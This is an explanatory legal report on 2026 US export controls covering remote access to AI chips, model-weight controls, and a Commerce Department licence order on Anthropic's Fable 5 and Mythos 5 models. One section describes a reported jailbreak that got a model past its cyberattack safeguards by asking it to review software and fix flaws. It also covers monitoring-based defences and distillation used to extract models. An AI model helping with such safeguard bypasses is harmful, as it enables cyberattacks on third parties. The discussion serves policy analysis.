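The November rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. It covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The licence requirement applies to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the hardware, not to the Chinese customer.

Suppose a server manufacturer sells Nvidia chips to a data centre in Japan, where most buyers can receive them without a licence. The manufacturer needs a licence if it knows that the centre will rent a large amount of computing power to a company in Shanghai. This applies even if an American cloud company owns the data centre, because the exclusion for American recipients in the separate five-country requirement does not apply to section 744.24.

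A customer counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of the 22 countries in Country Group D:5. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted even if the Beijing company owns it through several holding companies.

A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a reseller, because indirect access counts too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre's customers when they train or provide models for restricted companies. If a Singaporean developer rents chips to build a model for a company in Shanghai, the computing power the developer uses counts towards the limit.

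If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the operator must obtain a licence even if it had no part in the original import. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn buyers about this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control also applies to a US-origin chip built into a foreign-made server. A reseller who knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content.

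No licence exceptions are available, but BIS decides applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on direct sales. For example, BIS presumes it will refuse to let a Chinese company's Japanese subsidiary buy Nvidia's B200, but has no such presumption against a Japanese data centre that wants to rent the same chip to that subsidiary.

### What a supplier is expected to know

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier therefore can't avoid the license requirement by declining to ask who will use its chips.

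To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier should obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks should establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

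The supplier therefore has to investigate its customer's customers, even though it has no contract with them. A data centre may also have sold capacity to a reseller and not know who the end user is. It is easier for BIS to check that a company has kept the right records than to check that those records identify the real user. BIS can also send an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for particular shipments, which is useful when the government has intelligence that the supplier lacks.

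### The threshold in chips

A licence is necessary only if the data centre provides restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. With an H100 at 15,824 TPP, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Just 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed the limit, as would five of its 72-B200 cabinets. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive shipments of chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. The new limit instead applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use at one time.

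The limit covers computing power at a single data centre or across "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital connection can be enough to link them, so an operator can't split one large service between two buildings to stay below the threshold. But the published descriptions of the rule don't mention adding together what a Chinese company rents from operators whose systems are not linked, so the company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for many smaller jobs.

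Even one rental below the threshold can support a substantial training run. Running constantly at their theoretical peak, 758 H100s would take about five months to perform the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. At 40 per cent of the peak, they would take just over a year. Leading developers use far larger systems, so a single rented cluster within the limit is too small for a competitive training run, but it can still be used for research, training smaller models and running finished ones.

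BIS claims that an older provision, section 744.23, already requires a licence if a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A small data centre that mainly serves one Chinese company could therefore need a licence even if it is below the threshold of 758 H100s.

The table applies these rules to some hypothetical rentals. It assumes that the supplier or operator knows who the users are.

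| Rental | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A data centre in Japan rents 2,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai | Yes |
| Two linked data centres each rent 500 H100s to that company | Yes, because the total is 1,000 |
| A data centre with 5,000 H100s rents 500 to one Chinese company | No |
| A data centre with 800 H100s rents 500 to one Chinese company | No, but BIS claims that section 744.23 requires one |
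| A data centre in Texas rents 20,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No, because the chips have not left the United States |

The last case is a large gap. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that analysts consider it one of several remaining loopholes and blame haste for drafting errors in the rule. A chip in Texas is as useful to Chinese developers as one in Malaysia, which matters if the aim is to deny them computing power. However, an American location gives the government more ways to watch and regulate the operator.

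### Recommendation systems and existing customers

BIS made one exception, for computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system". Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, as shopping sites and social media apps do. A system that generates new content does not qualify. BIS requires a report from anyone who uses the exception.

The exception lets Chinese internet companies keep renting chips to run recommendation systems, a common commercial use. The system must be designed and used exclusively for recommendations, so a company that ran recommendations by day and trained a chatbot on the same chips at night would not qualify. A supplier would have trouble detecting this from outside.

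Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule does not define "significant", although WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. Operators that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". That threat is the main leverage the United States has over a foreign operator. BIS can't easily switch off chips in Malaysia, but it can stop the operator from obtaining more, and a data-centre company that cannot buy new chips will soon lose customers.

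### Does US law cover a foreign company's service?

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises it to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out a chip is a service, and under the new rule the company providing it may be entirely foreign. WilmerHale concludes that the rule appears to expand BIS's authority to cover that service as well as the hardware, and that it is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

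BIS's conduct supports these doubts. It issued the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 Act to foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other technologies through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS believed it needed the change. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it already has.

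The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. It will lapse if still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. According to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026), lawmakers were also pushing to include several export-control measures in the annual defence bill. A statute would settle the question of authority more securely than a rule, which a later administration could withdraw.

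The government's public defence is brief. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and said it brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. The rule calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", in a passage that The Vanguard USA quotes from TechCrunch.

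This defence is strongest for new sales, because BIS has long required licences for goods that will go to a prohibited use, and section 744.24 adds another such use. The defence is weaker when an operator takes on a Chinese customer for chips it already owns, because the chips neither move nor change owner. BIS can reply that a change of end use also counts as a transfer. But if every new rental can be a transfer, little seems to remain of the old principle that providing computing power is not an export. Wiley thinks BIS has narrowed the principle substantially without abolishing it.

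The provision for existing services is also legally unclear. A licence normally permits something a regulation would otherwise prohibit, but WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

### Were some earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS claims that its rules already covered some rented computing power. Section 744.23 has restricted exports of advanced chips for Chinese companies since 2023. BIS now interprets it as covering chips for a data centre where a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, which it defines as using more than half of the total computing power. BIS says companies in violation should disclose this voluntarily.

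A plausible argument supports this reading. If a Malaysian company buys 10,000 chips and reserves all of them for one Chinese tenant, it has in an ordinary sense bought them for that tenant. The tenant gets nearly everything it would gain from owning the chips, which the 2023 rule would have barred it from buying through a subsidiary.

The arguments against it are stronger, at least on whether companies had fair warning. The wording in force since 2023 did not expressly mention rentals, and BIS had not withdrawn its opinions that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR. In May 2025, BIS described model training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military use, which would be an odd description if it already considered such training illegal whenever one customer used most of a data centre. Wiley states flatly that the earlier controls did not bar such access. Buchanan Ingersoll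 & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that they "arguably did not prevent" it, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

BIS's two positions are compatible if the older provision covered only data centres that mainly served a Chinese company and the new one adds those where Chinese companies use a smaller but still large share. Even so, an operator that read the published guidance in 2024 would have had little reason to expect a 50 per cent test.

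The claim puts existing operators in a difficult position. To keep serving a large Chinese customer, an operator has to apply to BIS for a licence and describe the service. If that customer uses more than half of the data centre, the application could be evidence of a past violation. If the operator doesn't apply, it risks losing access to new chips.

### First reactions

BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule's authorship matters for enforcement because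 BIS has to decide licence applications and investigate violations under a rule it did not write.

The announcement also followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in South-east Asia. The company faces allegations that it passed chips to China but maintains that its business is lawful.

Data-centre operators have reacted differently depending on their customers. In The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*, Serene Nah of the American operator Digital Realty said the company would have to be "more selective" about tenants for a new site in Singapore. The site had more applicants than space, so Digital Realty could favour those able to import chips easily. Keppel, a Singaporean operator, expected no significant impact. Analysts at the Singaporean bank DBS saw higher risks for projects serving China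 and for independent companies that rent out AI chips.

Malaysia may have the most to lose. By June 2026 data centres there had signed agreements for 8.4 gigawatts of electricity. DBS linked about 30 per cent of this to US-headquartered companies but considered the users of the rest less clear, so the share that depends on Chinese demand is unknown. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He added that lenders hold back financing when an operator can't say when its chips will arrive. These forecasts do not separate the effect of section 744.24 from that of the new country-based licence requirement, which took effect on the same day.

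Singapore's government responded publicly on 16 November that it did not tolerate businesses that exploit their ties to the country to "circumvent or violate the laws of other countries" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It was also studying the details of the rule (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The statement did not endorse the rule or promise to enforce it. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister had announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. These disclosures could help BIS find large clusters, but they would not show who rents them.

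## Has any government controlled the export of AI models?

The United States has controlled the export of AI models twice. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to its control list, but it never enforced the requirement and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to one American developer, Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models. Anthropic took both offline worldwide within hours, and the department lifted most or all of the restrictions by the end of the month. The list entry applied to copies of a model, much as the chip controls apply to chips. The letter also covered people who only sent questions to a model on Anthropic's servers, and several legal commentators doubt that the government had the power to restrict that use.

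### The entry for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its chip quotas, also created an export control entry, ECCN 4E091. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry covered the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. The total includes operations from the initial training and any later training.

The threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk, and ten thousand H100s would need at least 117 days to reach it. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) estimates that the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the entry covered no existing model when BIS wrote it. BIS considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. The proxy becomes less reliable as training methods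 improve, because developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations.

A company needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule's text, states that applications faced a presumption of denial if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and the 18 partners in the top tier of the chip quotas.

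Companies from those 19 places could receive weights without a licence, even at a site in another country, if the site was outside Macau and the D:5 countries and met BIS's security conditions. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices, vet the people with access, and limit how quickly data could leave through each connection. Amazon could therefore have stored a covered model in its own data centre in Brazil, but BIS would probably have refused to let a Brazilian cloud company store the same model.

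The rule also exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the 19 places. For example, a Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an American developer could work with the weights in California, although showing them to her would otherwise have been a deemed export.

BIS did not restrict remote use of models. Its conditions for approved data-centre operators allowed them to give customers access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send prompts and receive answers, unless the United States placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources at home.

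### Published weights and the rising threshold

Entry 4E091 did not cover open-weight models because the EAR already excluded published technology. Controlling them would also have been impractical. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, points out that nobody can contain the spread of weights once they are public (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

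BIS extended this reasoning to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching that published model would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, every closed model trained with fewer would be exempt. Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted by Expansive US Export Control* (2025) concludes that the threshold would rise as open models improved.

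This spared American companies from needing a licence for something their foreign customers could download from a competitor. It also made the entry harder to apply than a fixed threshold would have been, because someone had to decide which published model was the most advanced and how much computation matching it would take. Developers could decide this themselves or ask BIS to classify their model.

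A company might also train an open model further and keep the result secret. The new model was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. Ordinary adjustments to an open model would have fallen far below that threshold.

### Models trained in other countries

BIS also adopted a foreign direct product rule for weights, which prevented developers from avoiding the entry by training their models abroad. BIS claimed jurisdiction over any covered model produced in a foreign "plant" if the plant, or a major component of it, was subject to the EAR and fell under the entries for advanced chips and computers. Perkins Coie explains that in practice this meant any covered model trained on US-controlled chips.

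A French company that trained a covered model on Nvidia chips in Sweden would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a company in India, and BIS would have refused it by default. The same would have applied if the French company had first fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular task) or stored the weights in a more compact form.

The rule used American dominance in chips to claim authority over foreign software. Enforcing that claim would have been difficult because BIS can trace the sale of a cluster of chips but has no obvious way to detect a foreign company copying a file from one foreign server to another.

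### Why BIS never enforced the entry

BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration abandoned the whole rule before the deadline. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's explanation that the rule had "stifled American innovation". BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the new requirements and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

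A press release does not repeal a regulation, however. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies have to judge for themselves how risky it is not to comply. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the agency had to submit it to Congress.

The entry stayed in the printed regulations for 22 months, until the rule of 19 November 2026 removed it. No company ever had to apply for a licence under it. Holland & Knight report that BIS also removed the product rule for foreign-trained weights and the exception for companies from partner countries.

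### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted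 to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

BIS had used such letters before to stop chip sales. This one went much further than entry 4E091, as the table shows for a model that the entry would have covered.

| Hypothetical event | Entry 4E091, had BIS enforced it | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer sends the weights to an Indian cloud company | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed |
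| It stores them in its own secure data centre in Japan | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Its permanent employee, a French citizen, works with them in California | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A customer in Germany sends the model a prompt | Not covered | Licence needed, on the department's reading |

Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as the only way to ensure compliance. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the requirement also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Boston, and websites normally have no record of their visitors' citizenship. Reddie says the shutdown may also have served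 a political purpose. It made the order's effects visible to American customers, but nobody has shown that Anthropic had a quicker way to comply.

The company's other models stayed online. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the two newest models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

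### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began with a reported jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to bypass its safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous it was and what happened before the letter.

David Sacks, previously the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's version of events, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarises in Lawfare (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak that he considered serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who similarly told Axios that the administration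 had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which it says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before the release, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release.

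Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present and that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Its defence relies on making jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and on monitoring users closely enough to catch the jailbreaks that succeed. It argues that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

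Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public evidence, because neither side has published a full demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter two days after the order. They are well placed to judge the vulnerabilities, although many probably also want such models for their own defensive work. But if the warning did come from Amazon, the company had little to gain by shutting Fable down, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

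If Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is right, removing Fable took away little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were its only concern. The government could answer that Fable could do much more than GPT-5.5 once its safeguards failed, so even a minor bypass was a warning of worse to come.

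Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had placed it on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. These events give some reason to suspect that the order was retaliation, but they do not show that the security concern was invented.

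### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick partly reversed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to named organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The company described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. It is unclear what Anthropic had changed.

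Unexpectedly, Mythos 5, which had the more restricted customer base, came back first, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had designed for the public, stayed offline. This makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the models, because it could check a short list of organisations but not millions of members of the public.

Fable 5 followed within days. The newsletter writer adakonig, in *The Wrong Lever*, dates the lifting of the order to 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. S&P Global (2026) also describes a change after about two and a half weeks of negotiations but calls it a partial reversal, so some licence requirement may have remained, for example on Mythos 5 for organisations outside the approved list.

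### The legal basis of the order

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve their purposes, in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

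The military-intelligence power is a poor legal basis for the order. The regulation targets specific countries, but the letter applied equally to a nurse in Norway and an intelligence officer in Beijing. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government's fear some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

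The department could reply that Anthropic had no reliable way to identify its users. A Chinese officer could open an account under a German name, so a requirement limited to Chinese users would not have kept him out. But this argument would justify extending almost any control on a few countries to the whole world. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic needed a licence for foreign employees whose identity it already knew. Rozenshtein notes that losing those employees might have kept the company from fixing the weakness that worried the government.

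The power to control emerging technologies is not tied to particular countries, so it suits a worldwide requirement better. But Congress attached a process to this power that involves other agencies and public notice, and a dispute soon arose over whether the department had to follow that process.

### Does a user who receives an answer receive an export?

Both powers apply only when there is an export, a reexport or a transfer. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, they send a prompt to a server, which runs the model and sends back an answer. The weights stay on the server. Whether this counts as an export depends on what the user is considered to have received.

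Sending a copy of unpublished weights abroad transmits the technology itself, and Rozenshtein considers this the clearest fit for export-control law. Showing the weights to a foreign employee in the United States is probably a deemed export for the same reason. But a control on weights alone would not have affected Fable's customers, who never had a copy.

A model's answer could be an export because of its content. The EAR control information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, as well as goods and software. If a model sent a user in Shanghai a controlled method for making advanced chips, it would be odd for this to be legal only because a machine wrote the text. Rozenshtein suggests that some of Fable's answers, such as those that help with a cyberattack, could count as controlled technology.

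That theory would justify blocking certain answers, but Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole. Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary. Most answers, such as a recipe or a summary of a contract, contain no controlled technology. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

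The department therefore needed to argue more broadly that access to the model is itself a release of the model. Existing guidance contradicts this. In old opinions that Mayer Brown found still on the BIS website in June 2026, BIS said that remote access to software or computing power is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so "potential access" is not enough. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

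The AI Diffusion Rule is further evidence against the claim, because BIS did not regard every answer from a model as an export. The rule, its first control for models, expressly allowed approved operators to offer access through an API. BIS recognised that users might try to extract a model through that connection, so it required operators to secure it.

Extraction is still the government's best argument. A developer can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review expects the department to argue that access counts as release because it makes distillation possible.

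The journal answers with a comparison from software. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This comparison helps Anthropic with foreign users inside the country, but less with users abroad, because sending them object code is still an export. A better reply is that distillation takes a very large number of answers, so the risk of it could justify restricting bulk use by an AI developer but not a single question from a Canadian lawyer.

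Harvard Law Review also raises the exclusion for published technology as a possible defence for Anthropic, because the company had released Fable to the public. The defence looks weak on its own, since Anthropic had published none of the weights. It works better as a response to the government's theory that giving people access to a model releases the model. Under that theory, Anthropic had already released Fable to anyone who opened an account between 9 and 12 June.

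Under the rules in force in June 2026, a foreign user who sends a prompt and receives an ordinary answer has probably not received an export. An answer that contains controlled technology is probably an export, and a copy of the weights clearly is. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law similarly, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on cloud access that BIS had asked for.

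No court had ruled on the question when these commentators wrote. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority and that Fable was "informational material", a category that includes books and films and that Congress has protected from some sanctions. If the court dismisses the case because the restrictions are gone, the question will stay open.

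### Objections in Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, set out in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had tested all models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. Finally, they asked whether the department had followed the process for emerging technologies and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

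Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. His answer describes BIS's usual practice with such letters, but it does not settle the narrower point in the members' question, whether the department had to consult other agencies once it also relied on the power over emerging technologies.

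Kessler neither confirmed nor denied a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. He said the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, objected to ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of publishing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

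Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear standards and technical evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. Rozenshtein likewise concludes that Congress has to create a proper framework if the government wants to switch leading models on and off. An is-informed letter lets the government act quickly, which matters if a dangerous capability is spreading. But the government doesn't have to publish its evidence or apply the same test to a competitor, so other developers can learn little from the letter about what they must do.

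### What power over models remains

Since November 2026 the control list has had no entry specifically for model weights. An American developer can generally send its weights to a customer in Brazil or India without a licence, unless another entry covers them. Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, so the developer would need a licence to send them to Huawei or any other company on the Entity List. The rules on embargoed countries and military uses also apply.

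The new data-centre rule restricts hosted models only indirectly, through the chips abroad that a developer uses to provide them to Chinese companies.

BIS could also create a new list entry quickly. Mayer Brown suggest that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for technologies that do not yet have their own entry. With a published entry, every developer could at least see which capabilities require a licence. It would still be unclear whether access to a model is an export.

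Sanctions law is another possible basis for controlling model exports, since the Treasury already uses it to ban certain cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker basis for an order like the one in June. The sanctions statute protects informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

The quickest way to impose controls is still to send another letter. Lutnick reserved the right in June to change both the restrictions and the list of approved organisations. Kessler told the July hearing that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the president's executive order of 2 June. Under that order, developers can voluntarily show the government their models up to 30 days before release. A company might well agree to this review if it believes it could immediately lose every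 foreign customer by refusing.

At least one other developer has limited a release at the government's request. According to Mayer Brown, on the day of Lutnick's second letter, the developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step.

BIS sends is-informed letters confidentially, so the public may not learn of every use of the power. The letter to Anthropic became known because the company announced it and Bloomberg then published the text. A developer that received a similar letter before releasing a model could delay the release without saying why.

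## How many jurisdictions control AI chips, chipmaking equipment or model weights?

As of December 2026, legal texts confirm that two jurisdictions, the United States and the European Union (EU), control data-centre AI chips defined by performance (28 states if each EU member is counted separately). These two and Japan (29 states) also control chipmaking equipment that the Wassenaar lists leave out. No government is known to list model weights now that the United States has removed its entry. These figures are minimums because the contents of several other control lists, including those of the United Kingdom, South Korea and Taiwan, are unconfirmed.

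### Five tests

The count depends on what qualifies as a control, so the tests need to be explicit:

- Model weights: the control list has a standing entry for the weights of AI models. A letter to one company, such as the one Anthropic received, does not qualify.
- AI chips: the list has an entry that catches data-centre chips by how fast they do the kind of arithmetic AI uses.
- Chipmaking equipment: the government controls machines that the Wassenaar lists do not cover.
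- Re-export and transit: anyone who re-exports AI chips, or moves them through the territory, needs a permit or has to notify the authorities.
- Catch-all only: the government passes none of the other tests, but it can require a licence for an unlisted item because of how the buyer might use it.

The tests look at what the law says, and not at how strictly officials apply it.

The wording of the AI chip test matters because the Wassenaar lists have covered powerful computers for decades. The EU's copy of those lists controls computers whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70. This score counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. For a group of ordinary processors that share memory, it is

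adjusted peak performance = 0.3 × total 64-bit operations per second (in trillions)

Suppose a server has eight processors, each of which does 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second. It scores 8 × 40 × 0.3 = 96 and needs a licence. If the designer replaces most of the 64-bit circuits with 8-bit ones, so that each processor does only 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, the server becomes better at AI, but its score falls to 2.4 and this control no longer covers it.

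Some older entries also sound more relevant than they are. The lists include "neural computers", but define them as machines whose hardware can change the connections between its components based on earlier data. A standard AI chip runs a neural network as software, so it does not obviously fit that definition. If these older entries were enough to pass the test, nearly every country that applies the Wassenaar lists would pass, and the count would not reflect the controls introduced since 2022.

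### Does the EU's "500 series" cover AI accelerators?

The EU's export controls cover Nvidia's H100, although summaries of the law can give the opposite impression. In November 2025 the EU added the "500 series" to its dual-use list, a group of entries whose codes have 5 as the third character. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* and ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, a notice from a research unit at the University of Liège, both illustrate the new controls on advanced computing chips with field-programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Controls on those devices alone would not cover the H100.

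Entry 3A501.a.16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) covers any integrated circuit with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. Entry 4A507 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain such a chip. A separate entry, 3A502.i, covers equipment built around programmable logic, with a threshold based on the number of inputs to its logic tables.

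The EU calculates TPP as the United States does, so a chip reaches the threshold at 375 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

375 × 16 = 6,000

The H100 and H200, at 15,824, and the B200, at about 36,000, are far above the EU threshold. The A100, at 4,992, falls between the American threshold of 4,800 and the EU one. A dealer in Munich therefore doesn't need an EU licence for an A100 because of its performance, but may still need an American one. The EU list covers used goods as well as new ones, which will matter more as data centres replace their H100s and resell them.

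The EU entry is simpler than the American one and covers less. It adds up the performance of all the processing units on one integrated circuit, but it has no test of performance density. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, which puts it in the strictest American category, but the EU does not list it. Entry 3A501 also does not mention high-bandwidth memory, which BIS has controlled since December 2024.

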